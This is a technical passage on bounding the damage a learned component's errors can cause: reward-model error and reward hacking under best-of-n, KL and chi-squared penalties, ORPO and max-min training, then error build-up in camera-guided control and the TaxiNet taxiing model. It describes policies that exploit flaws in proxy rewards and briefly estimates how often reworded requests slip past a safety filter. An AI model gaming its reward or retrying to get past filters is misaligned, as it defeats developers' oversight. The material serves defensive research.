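The classifiers in the previous sections only label or block what reaches them, but a reward model also shapes behaviour, because developers train a policy to produce answers that score well. Suppose a program draws 64 equally good answers from a chatbot and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. If the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chosen answer's score is on average 0.47 above the mean, but its true reward is the same as the others'. Picking by score favours answers with large positive errors, so the error on chosen answers is worse than the error developers measure on ordinary ones.

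The four kinds of limit on a reward model's error described in an earlier section give very different guarantees about a policy trained on the proxy reward.

### A limit on the largest error

Suppose the proxy reward is never more than ε away from the true reward, and developers find the policy with the highest average proxy reward. Its true reward is at most ε below its proxy reward. The policy that is really best has a proxy reward at most ε below its own true reward, and that proxy reward can't be higher than the chosen policy's. Therefore

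true reward of the chosen policy ≥ true reward of the best policy − 2ε

With ε = 0.1, a reward model could give a score of 0.6 to both an answer worth 0.7 and an answer worth 0.5. A developer who picks the worse answer loses 0.2, which is 2ε, so the bound is sharp.

An agent that acts repeatedly can lose 2ε at every step. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 20 out of a possible 100. The loss reaches 20 if the agent makes a single choice between a situation that gives a reward of 0.7 at every step for ever and one that gives 0.5, the proxy scores both at 0.6, and the agent picks the worse one.

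An error that is the same everywhere causes no loss, so developers can replace 2ε with the gap between the largest and smallest error. If every error is between 0.05 and 0.15, the loss per step is at most 0.1 rather than 0.3.

This guarantee holds however different the new policy is from the reference policy. But, as explained earlier, nobody can establish a useful ε for a program that writes text. *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) discusses the same difficulty in a related problem, where the rewards are exact but the agent plans with an approximate model of its environment. It calls the largest error a "rather unforgiving" measure. The largest error can shrink slowly as data accumulate, and most learning algorithms reduce some kind of average error instead.

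### A limit on the mean-square error

Developers can estimate an average error from a sample, but the resulting guarantee depends on how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. For each answer, let *L* be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the variance of *L* over the reference policy's answers. It is 0 if the two policies are identical. If the new policy gives only the top-scoring tenth of the reference policy's answers, in the same proportions, *L* is 10 for those answers and 0 for the rest, so χ² is 9.

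The average error under the new policy equals the average of *L* × error under the reference policy. Switching to the new policy therefore changes the average error by the average of (*L* − 1) × error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most √(χ² × mean-square error), so

true gain ≥ proxy gain − √(χ² × mean-square error)

where a gain is the new policy's average reward minus the reference policy's. In an earlier example, 1,000 answers with an observed mean-square error of 0.04 gave an upper limit of about 0.08. The table shows how much of the proxy gain could then be error, with rewards between 0 and 1.

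| Answers the new policy gives | χ² | Largest part of the proxy gain that could be error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference policy | 0 | 0 |
| Only the top-scoring half | 1 | 0.28 |
| Only the top-scoring tenth | 9 | 0.85 |
| Only the top-scoring hundredth | 99 | All of it |

The worst case requires an error proportional to *L* − 1, so the proxy most overrates the answers whose probability the new policy has increased most. This is pessimistic but not far-fetched, since training on the proxy increases the probability of overrated answers.

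The formula compares the new policy with the reference policy, not with the best possible one. If the new policy's proxy reward is at least as high as the best policy's, its true reward is lower than the best policy's by at most the root-mean-square error times the sum of the two policies' values of √χ². This guarantee is also useless if the best policy is very different from the reference policy.

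### Answers that the reference policy never gives

If the reference policy never gives a particular answer, *L* is infinite for that answer and the formula doesn't apply. The mean-square error and the correlation are measured on samples from the reference policy, so the proxy's error on that answer could be any size without affecting them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives the same result, with no lower limit on the worst possible true reward in situations the reference policy never visits.

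A language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so *L* is finite, but it can be extremely large. The highest-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found when they searched a reward model has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the chat model. If a new policy wrote that string in 1% of its answers, χ² would be about 10⁵⁷⁸.

A known range for the true reward bounds the loss in situations that the reference policy never visits. If the true reward is between 0 and 1 and the policy spends 1% of its time in such situations, they can lower its average true reward by at most 0.01. Developers can use this bound for those situations and the chi-squared formula for the rest.

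### A limit on the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* using the correlation *r* between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when *r* is positive but a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition excludes proxies that were poor from the start, and the reference policy is a natural baseline because developers could have kept it.

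To derive a guarantee, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then

true = *r* × proxy + √(1 − *r*²) × remainder

where the remainder also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Write *G* for the new policy's average proxy reward. The first term contributes *rG* to the true gain. The remainder could lower the gain by at most √(1 − *r*²) × √χ², by the same argument as for the mean-square error.

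This can be improved slightly. Part of the change in the policy is a simple tilt towards answers with higher proxy rewards, and such a tilt doesn't change the remainder's average, because the two are uncorrelated. The tilt accounts for *G*² of the chi-squared divergence, which leaves

true gain ≥ *rG* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *G*²)

This is the bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. It is sharp if the correlation is all that developers know, because some true reward with the right correlation reaches it exactly. The earlier bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is

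true gain ≥ (*G* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*

Both formulas equal zero when *G* = √((1 − *r*²)χ²), so they guarantee an improvement for the same policies, but the newer one guarantees a larger improvement.

*G*/√χ² is the correlation between *L* and the proxy reward, so the condition sets a minimum correlation between the changes in the policy and the proxy. The minimum is 0.44 when *r* = 0.9 and 0.87 when *r* = 0.5. With a weak proxy, the guarantee therefore holds only if the changes follow the proxy closely. Training that also changes other habits, such as the length or tone of answers, lowers the correlation, and the guarantee soon stops holding.

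### Choosing the best of *n* answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to draw *n* answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Consider an answer that scores higher than a share *u* of the reference policy's answers. The program keeps it only if the other *n* − 1 answers all score lower, so *L* = *nuⁿ*⁻¹. The average of *L*² is *n*²/(2*n* − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

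χ² = (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1)

The table assumes a correlation of 0.9 and a normally distributed proxy reward. Gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy.

| *n* | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, sharp bound | Guaranteed true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 3.27 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
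| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 2.07 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.34 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The proxy reward keeps rising with *n*, but the guarantee peaks at *n* = 8 and disappears just before *n* = 60. A cleverer selection method would hardly help, since the largest gain any policy can guarantee from these facts is 0.81. A weaker correlation greatly reduces the guarantee. With *r* = 0.7, it peaks at 0.39 with *n* = 3 and disappears by *n* = 16. With *r* = 0.4, it is only 0.11 at *n* = 2 and disappears by *n* = 4.

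The chosen answers can still be better than ordinary ones when the guarantee at *n* = 64 is negative. If the two rewards are jointly normal, for example, the true gain is *r* times the proxy gain, or 2.11, and it keeps growing as *n* increases.

In the worst case, the correlation is still 0.9, but true reward falls at the highest proxy rewards. It is 1.5 standard deviations above average at the 90th percentile of proxy reward, 0.3 below average at the 99th, and 1.7 below at the 99.9th. A reward model might behave like this if almost all its highest scores went to answers that exploit some flaw in it. Developers who measured the correlation on a random sample of 300 answers could easily overlook the pattern, because only about three of those answers would be in the top 1%.

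### KL penalties and the tail of the error

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually limit the change in the policy with a different measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log *L* over the new policy's answers. Training maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of this divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that training with this penalty may not increase the true reward at all if the error has a heavy tail.

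The proof uses a policy that almost always copies the reference policy but occasionally gives an answer with a huge error. If a share 1/*t* of its answers have errors above *t*, the average proxy reward rises by about 1 or more. The table shows how far this change moves the policy from the reference policy when the reference policy's errors exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻*ᵗ* (a light tail).

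| *t* | KL divergence, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 9.8 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.99 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed to reach a given proxy reward shrinks towards zero as the policy exploits rarer and larger errors. A policy can therefore reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

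The name "catastrophic Goodhart" may suggest more harm than the theorem implies. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average stays close to the reference policy's average when the KL divergence is small. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss to √(KL/2). A small KL divergence therefore rules out a large loss, but it doesn't show that training improved the true reward. At a KL divergence of 2, the limit reaches 1, which is the largest possible loss, so it no longer gives any protection. Choosing the best of 64 answers already gives a KL divergence of 3.2.

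The theorem also only shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the policies in their proof are one of many families that score well.

A chi-squared penalty rules out this trick, because the penalty in the third column grows. But this works only if the mean-square error is finite. If errors exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*^1.5, their variance is infinite, and the same trick at *t* = 10,000 has a χ² of only 0.01.

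Light tails allow a much better guarantee. Suppose the remainder in the correlation formula has tails no heavier than a standard normal distribution's, in the sense that the average of exp(*λ* × remainder) is at most exp(*λ*²/2) for every *λ*. Then

true gain ≥ *rG* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(2 × KL)

Choosing the best of *n* answers gives a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows slowly with *n*. The table again assumes a correlation of 0.9 and a normally distributed proxy.

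| *n* | Guaranteed by the correlation alone | Guaranteed by the correlation and the tail limit | Expected if the rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.59 |
| 64 | −0.10 | 1.01 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | −6.7 | 1.42 | 2.92 |

If the tail limit holds, both guarantees hold, and developers can use the larger one. For large *n*, knowing the tail helps far more than a slightly higher correlation.

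Kwa and colleagues prove a different result for light-tailed error. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. They say that independence seems to fail in practice, and that the theorem becomes false if the assumption is weakened in obvious ways. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The error averages 0 at every level of true reward, but it varies only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. Very high proxy rewards then nearly always come from large errors on mediocre answers in that range. Kwa and colleagues say the true reward approaches 0 as the penalty weakens. It should approach 1, because an answer at the top of the range needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given proxy reward, but in either case the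 true reward stops growing.

### What measurements of reward models show

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. Their search for high-scoring strings also gives some evidence about KL penalties. If a policy wrote the highest-scoring string they found in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would be 13.35, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.03. A developer could get far more reward for the same divergence by picking high-scoring ordinary answers.

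These results make the trick with rare, huge errors unlikely for those reward models, but they don't explain why Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that true reward eventually fell as they optimised harder against small reward models. That shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent, because answers with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

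Developers can remove a heavy upper tail by capping the proxy reward. This works well if extreme scores are meaningless. Kwa and colleagues warn against it when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades shares, because a capped reward gives the agent no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical, and tested a chi-squared penalty in more realistic environments.

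### Penalising changes in where a policy goes

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, it is enough to compare the optimised policy's answers with the reference policy's. But an agent that acts many times can reach very different situations through small changes in its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated patient who has type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward included the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the reference policy but left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

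They therefore compare *occupancy*, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. All the formulas above still hold if *L* is a ratio of occupancies instead of answer probabilities. They also prove that, in general, limiting only the change in actions can't guarantee any gain in true reward.

Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises

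proxy reward − *λ*√χ²

with the chi-squared divergence measured on occupancy. They tested several penalties in the five environments mentioned earlier. In the pandemic simulator, a policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy ignores political costs. In the tomato gridworld, a robot waters plants, but the proxy also pays it to stand in a sprinkler from which every plant looks watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

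| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every environment. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but it led to almost no improvement in the pandemic simulator and a slight loss in the glucose simulator. The chi-squared penalty helped the language model only a little, and occupancy made no difference there because each conversation had one answer.

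These figures are probably better than developers would achieve in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, but developers can't observe the true reward when they need a proxy.

### Training against the worst reward that fits the correlation

*Max-min training* directly maximises the guaranteed true gain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains a policy to do as well as possible against an adversary that chooses the worst true reward with correlation *r* to the proxy. The sharp bound above gives the result of the adversary's choice, so no search is needed.

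The errors share a fixed total variance, so if the adversary makes the reward very low in one situation, it can lower rewards less in others. This makes it weaker than an adversary limited only by a maximum error ε, which can make every reward as low as ε allows at the same time.

Each training iteration runs the current policy, rescales its proxy rewards and estimates *L* for the situations the policy reaches. It then calculates the guaranteed gain and adjusts the policy to increase it. The table compares max-min training with ORPO in the same environments. Its worst-case values are in standard deviations under the reference policy and exclude unvisited situations.

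| Environment | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

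Max-min training had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments. It also got a higher true reward than the reference policy in all five, while ORPO did worse than the reference in the pandemic simulator. But ORPO got a higher true reward than max-min training in the traffic, tomato and language-model environments, so max-min training gave up some true reward there to protect against the worst case.

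All the worst cases are negative, although copying the reference policy gives a worst case of exactly 0. Max-min training therefore fell short of the best value of its objective in every environment, and none of the trained policies was guaranteed to beat the reference. Their higher true rewards are experimental results for five particular true reward functions.

Some of the reported worst cases also don't fit the formula. For one traffic policy, the reported worst case is −2,795 at an assumed correlation of 0.1, −268 at 0.3 and −22 at 0.9. The formula uses the same *G* and χ² for all three, so if −268 is correct, the worst case should be about −281 at 0.1 and −120 at 0.9. The large differences between methods in the traffic and pandemic environments may still be real, but the exact figures are unreliable.

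One possible cause is the estimate of *L*. For occupancy, *L* can't be calculated exactly, so both methods estimate it by training a second classifier to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Suppose a new policy spends 1% of its time in a situation that accounts for one in a million of the reference policy's steps. That situation alone adds about 100 to χ², but a sample of 10,000 steps from the reference policy would probably not include it. Training this classifier for longer roughly halved the time ORPO spent in unvisited traffic situations. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the classifier identified no unvisited situations, perhaps because it couldn't detect them.

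The tomato gridworld is small enough to check directly how often a trained policy enters situations that the reference policy never visited. The policy from max-min training spent about one step in 100,000 in such situations, compared with three for ORPO with the better classifier. In the situations that the reference policy visited, ORPO with the better classifier had the better worst case, −1.09 against −1.37. Max-min training is therefore safer overall only if an unvisited situation could be worse than about −13,500 standard deviations.

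### Using what is known about the reward

The set of true rewards with a given correlation includes many implausible ones. Developers can narrow the set if they know what the true reward depends on. A second version of max-min training assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown, non-negative weights.

Under this assumption, the worst case was 0.20 in the traffic environment and 0.65 in the pandemic one. Both values are positive, so they guarantee improvement if the assumption holds and the estimates of *L* are right. But the true rewards in these tests included features that the proxy left out, such as commuting time and political cost. When the adversary could use the true reward's features instead, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

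The worst-case weights can also help developers find flaws in a proxy. In the traffic environment, the adversary put most weight on the distance between cars for most of the policies, so developers could check whether the proxy measures that distance properly.

Another pessimistic approach combines several reward models, so that a policy gains less from one model's mistakes. In the language-model environment, a policy optimised against such an ensemble reached a true reward of 16.12, above the reference policy's 15.97 but below the rewards from both ORPO and max-min training. An ensemble can't correct errors that all its members share, just as combining safety filters doesn't help with requests they all miss.

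### When nobody knows the correlation

Both methods need a value for *r*, and a wrong value can do serious harm. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports results in four of the environments for nine assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. Max-min training beat the reference policy's true reward in only 13 of 36 cases. In the traffic environment, it did so only at correlations of 0.3 and 0.4. ORPO beat the reference in 15 cases, but those tests covered a narrow range of penalties, and a wider search might have produced better results.

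The max-min experiments chose the *r* with the best worst case, which doesn't require the true reward. But assuming a higher correlation usually improves the worst case without any new evidence, because it leaves the adversary fewer choices. In the glucose environment this rule picked 0.9, although 0.8 would have given a better true reward (−33,300 instead of −48,200).

If developers can get trusted scores for some of the reference policy's answers, they can estimate *r* and use its lower confidence limit. For a correlation of 0.90 in 300 answers, Fisher's transformation gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.88. Using that limit lowers the guarantee for the best of 8 answers only from 0.80 to 0.72. Even with the same correlation in 30 answers, the lower limit is 0.82 and the guarantee is 0.53.

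Fisher's transformation assumes that the two rewards are jointly normal, which excludes the worst cases that the bound is meant to cover. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a true reward 100 standard deviations below average and an ordinary proxy score. Including these answers lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.64, but a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none of them. A limit that doesn't assume a distribution needs a cap on both rewards, as with the mean-square error.

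The trusted scores can be wrong too. Random mistakes by raters usually lower the measured correlation, which makes the bound more conservative. Mistakes that the reward model has learned from the same raters, such as a preference for confident answers, raise the measured correlation.

Developers could instead choose a policy that does reasonably well whatever the correlation *r* is. For each possible *r*, a policy's regret would be the difference between its worst case and the best worst case that any policy could achieve. Developers would pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This remains a proposal, and it would still rely on estimates of *L*.

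Developers who can already run the new policy may not need the correlation. If people rate 400 of its answers and 400 of the reference policy's, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1 under both policies, the difference between the average ratings has a standard error of 0.07. That is precise enough to distinguish a true gain of 2.11 from one of −0.10 for the best of 64 answers. This comparison wouldn't reveal rare disasters or show how the next policy would perform after further training.

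## Systems that act repeatedly on what a learned component reports

When a camera guides a vehicle, each reading leads to an action that moves the vehicle, and the new position determines the next image. One wrong reading can put the vehicle in a place where the next reading is more likely to be wrong.

### How error builds up

Suppose a robot follows a line on the floor. At each step a camera estimates the robot's distance from the line, and the controller steers back by a tenth of that estimate. If the estimate is wrong by at most 1 m, the next distance is at most 0.9 times the current one plus 0.1 m. The general form is

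next error ≤ *L* × current error + ε

where *L* is the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks in one step, and ε is the most that one step can add. Starting from zero, the error after *k* steps is at most ε(1 + *L* + … + *L*ᵏ⁻¹). If *L* is below 1, this sum stays below ε/(1 − *L*), like the discounted losses in the previous section. The table uses ε = 0.1 m.

| *L* | Largest error after 20 steps | After 50 steps | Limit |
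|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 m | 0.99 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 2 m | 5 m | None |
| 1.1 | 5.7 m | 116 m | None |

The 1 m limit is sharp, because the robot ends up 1 m from the line if the camera is always wrong by 1 m in the same direction. If the camera were instead wrong by 1 m to the left or right at random, independently at each step, the robot's distance from the line would have a standard deviation of 0.23 m. A badly mounted camera is wrong in the same direction every time, so relying on the 0.23 m figure requires evidence that the errors cancel out.

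### Keeping a vehicle where its camera works

A fixed ε is often unrealistic, because a learned camera system is usually most accurate near the positions in its training data. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, give the controller a limit on perception error that grows with distance from those positions. Write *R* for the largest error at the training positions, *S* for the extra error per metre away from them, and *d* for the vehicle's distance from the nearest one. Then

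perception error ≤ *R* + *S* × *d*

The controller determines how far perception errors push the vehicle. If it plans to go at most *d*₀ from the training positions, and a perception error of 1 m can push it at most *g* metres further, then

*d* ≤ *d*₀ + *g* × perception error

Each inequality depends on the other, and solving them together gives

perception error ≤ (*R* + *S* × *d*₀)/(1 − *gS*)

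provided that *gS* is below 1. (The published formula leaves out the *S* before *d*₀, which makes the bound too low when *S* is above 1.) With *R* = 0.1 m, *S* = 0.2 and *d*₀ = 0.5 m, a controller with *g* = 1 has a perception error of at most 0.25 m and stays within 0.75 m of the training positions. With *g* = 4 these limits rise to 1 m and 4.5 m, and with *g* = 5 there is no limit at all. If the value of *S* holds only within 2 m of the training positions, *g* can be at most 3.

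Dean and colleagues therefore add a limit on *g* when they design the controller, which may make the vehicle respond more slowly to changes in its route. They also construct examples in which a controller that breaks the condition becomes unstable, so the condition cannot be relaxed in general.

Tests of the method used images from the driving simulator CARLA and two ways of estimating position from those images, one of which was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. Over 200 runs, the new controllers kept the vehicle near the training positions, while standard controllers drove it away from those positions until perception failed.

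The guarantee still requires a value for *S*, which Dean and colleagues estimate by sampling points around each training position, taking the steepest increase in error they find, and adding a margin that relies on the error being smooth. At 10 sample points per direction, a position with two coordinates requires 100 points and one with six requires a million. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) also designs controllers for errors that depend on position and may be badly biased, using neural networks for both the controller and the proof that it is stable.

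### The wrapping effect

Tracking several quantities with interval arithmetic can give a growing bound even when the true error doesn't grow. Rauh, Lahme and colleagues (2023), in *Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches*, show this with two quantities that both start between −1 and 1. Their possible values form a square, which each step rotates by 45 degrees. The rotation doesn't change the square's size, but intervals can only describe a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the smallest such box around the tilted square is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates that whole box, including corners the true values never reach, so the box needed to contain it is larger still. After 20 steps the intervals run from −1,024 to 1,024.

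This wrapping effect can make a stable system look unstable. If each step also shrinks the square by a fifth, the true values are within 0.012 of zero after 20 steps, but the intervals run from −11.8 to 11.8.

In this example, the analyst can avoid the problem by combining all the rotations first and drawing one box at the end. That generally doesn't work when the steps are nonlinear or themselves contain uncertain numbers. Rauh and colleagues list shapes that follow rotations better than boxes do, such as ellipsoids and zonotopes (shapes made by adding line segments together). They recommend these two as a compromise between accuracy and speed for calculations that run while the system operates.

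### Misses that may come together

Many systems fail because of occasional wrong readings rather than gradual drift. Suppose a car's detector misses an obstacle on 0.1% to 1% of video frames. The chance that it misses at least once in 100 frames depends heavily on how misses on different frames are related.

| Event | Frames independent | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss in 100 frames | 10% to 63% | 0.1% to 100% |
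| A miss on every one of 10 frames | 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ | 0% to 1% |

The 0.1% figure applies if the detector misses all 100 frames on one drive in a thousand and none on the others, and the 100% figure applies if every drive has exactly one miss. Scattered misses are the most dangerous kind for a car that brakes hard at any misreading. If the car needs only one detection in 10 frames to stop in time, clustered misses are much worse. They are also more likely in practice, since an obstacle that is hard to see on one frame is usually hard to see on the next.

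A limit on repeated misses greatly lowers the bound on the chance of a long run of misses. If the detector misses 1% of frames, and misses the next frame at most half the time after any run of misses, the chance of 10 misses in a row is at most 1% × 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. Engineers can measure how often misses repeat from labelled video, but not from a shuffled set of separate images.

The safety filter has the same problem when a user rewords a blocked request and tries again. With a miss rate of 2% to 8% on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 33% to 81% if the attempts are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

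### From misread images to transition probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it mistook each true state for another. They used those counts to replace the camera and network with a table of probabilities, so the analysis doesn't depend on the network's size.

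The heading counts are enough for a small example. Suppose a simplified controller goes straight if TaxiNet outputs "straight" and steers the opposite way if it outputs "left" or "right". A plane that points left and steers further left fails by turning too far, and likewise for the right. This gives four states, with the transitions below.

| True heading | TaxiNet's reading | Next state | Images | Range of probability |
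|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | Straight | 4,748 | 65.9% to 69.0% |
| Straight | Left | Right | 2,139 | 28.9% to 31.9% |
| Straight | Right | Left | 148 | 1.7% to 2.6% |
| Left | Left | Straight | 2,010 | 94.3% to 96.8% |
| Left | Straight | Left | 91 | 3.2% to 5.7% |
| Left | Right | Turned too far | 0 | 0% to 0.3% |
| Right | Right | Straight | 1,017 | 48.4% to 54.7% |
| Right | Straight | Right | 744 | 34.7% to 40.8% |
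| Right | Left | Turned too far | 211 | 8.9% to 12.8% |

The ranges are Clopper–Pearson intervals, wide enough that all nine hold together with 95% confidence.

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken there. An *interval Markov decision process* gives each of those probabilities a range. A program called a model checker can find the highest probability of failure by working backwards from the last step. With one reading left, a plane pointing right has at most a 12.8% chance of turning too far. With two left, a plane pointing straight has at most about a 4.1% chance, nearly all of it from turning right (31.9%) and then turning too far (12.8%).

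At each earlier step, the program gives the most dangerous next state the highest probability its range allows, then does the same for the next most dangerous, while leaving every other state at least its minimum. For a plane pointing right, failure gets 12.8%. Staying right could get up to 40.8%, but returning to straight must get at least 48.4% and the probabilities must add up to 100%, so staying right gets only 38.8%.

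After 10 steps from a straight start, the chance of having turned too far is between 22% and 34%. Treating the observed shares as exact gives 28%.

This calculation lets the probabilities vary within their ranges from step to step, which makes it fast but can widen the resulting interval. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried to calculate a confidence interval with each unknown probability held fixed over time. That requires a single large formula that repeats the same quantities many times, and the program could not get beyond three moves within two hours.

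The reading that never occurred in the images may still have a nonzero probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues left transitions that were never observed out of most of their confidence calculations, after finding that this made very little difference over a few moves. It can matter a great deal over a long period. If the true probability is 0, a plane pointing left never fails this way, but if it is 0.28%, a thousand readings in that position give a 94% chance of at least one failure. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, require the probability of every possible transition to have a lower limit above zero, because their model-checking methods need a fixed set of possible transitions. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends verification to probability ranges that include zero,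 where the problem becomes similar to a game against an opponent.

### The full taxiing model

The full model by Păsăreanu and colleagues has five positions across the taxiway and three headings, and its controller uses estimates of both. They also tested a check that uses rules extracted from the network's internal values to reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. Multiplying out the published probabilities for a plane that starts centred and straight gives these results over 29 moves.

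| Event | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far | 25% | 13% |
| Gives up after ten rejected images | Not applicable | About 1 in a million |

These failure rates are for a very coarse model, in which one wrong turn can be fatal, and not for a real aeroplane. Comparing the rates is more useful, and suggests that the check prevents many failures. But the low chance of giving up depends on the assumption that each new image passes or fails independently. If glare on the lens caused the first rejection, the next nine images would probably be rejected too, and the chance of ten rejections at any one move could be as high as 18%.

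The same problem affects the readings themselves. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. Suppose half the images of a plane pointing right were dark, and all 211 dangerous misreadings came from those. The rate of dangerous misreadings in the dark would be 21%, well above the range of 8.9% to 12.8%, and it would stay at that level all night. Letting the probabilities vary within their ranges doesn't account for this, so engineers need separate counts for each condition.

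At the other extreme, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses TaxiNet without probabilities and assumes that its readings can be arbitrarily wrong. That assumption holds however the lighting changes, but in the four-state example it allows a failure after two readings, so the bound on the failure rate is vacuous.

### What later studies changed

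A model has to divide positions into a limited number of tiles, and Cleaveland and colleagues address the error this causes because a detector's accuracy varies within each tile. Counting more images can't fix this error. If the detector finds 99% of obstacles at 20 m and 91% at 30 m, an interval around the 95% average is wrong for a car at 30 m. They estimate how accuracy changes within a tile and allow for it in the intervals. In simulated emergency braking with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, their safety estimates were conservative, unlike those from simpler methods.

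Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, show how loose the result can be. In one test, a simulated vehicle has to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The model checker guaranteed at least a 69% chance of success when the vehicle started from the far corner, but the vehicle succeeded in every ordinary test run. Much of the gap arises because the model has to allow for the vehicle being anywhere inside each tile. Only about a fifth of the model's transitions occurred in the real system.

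Tile size alone can determine whether the bound is useful. In a separate comparison, the guarantee was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5% with tiles 0.75 units wide and 99.98% with tiles 0.5 units wide. The last figure is much higher than the 69% above, which also used 0.5-unit tiles, so the comparison probably used a different start or noise level.

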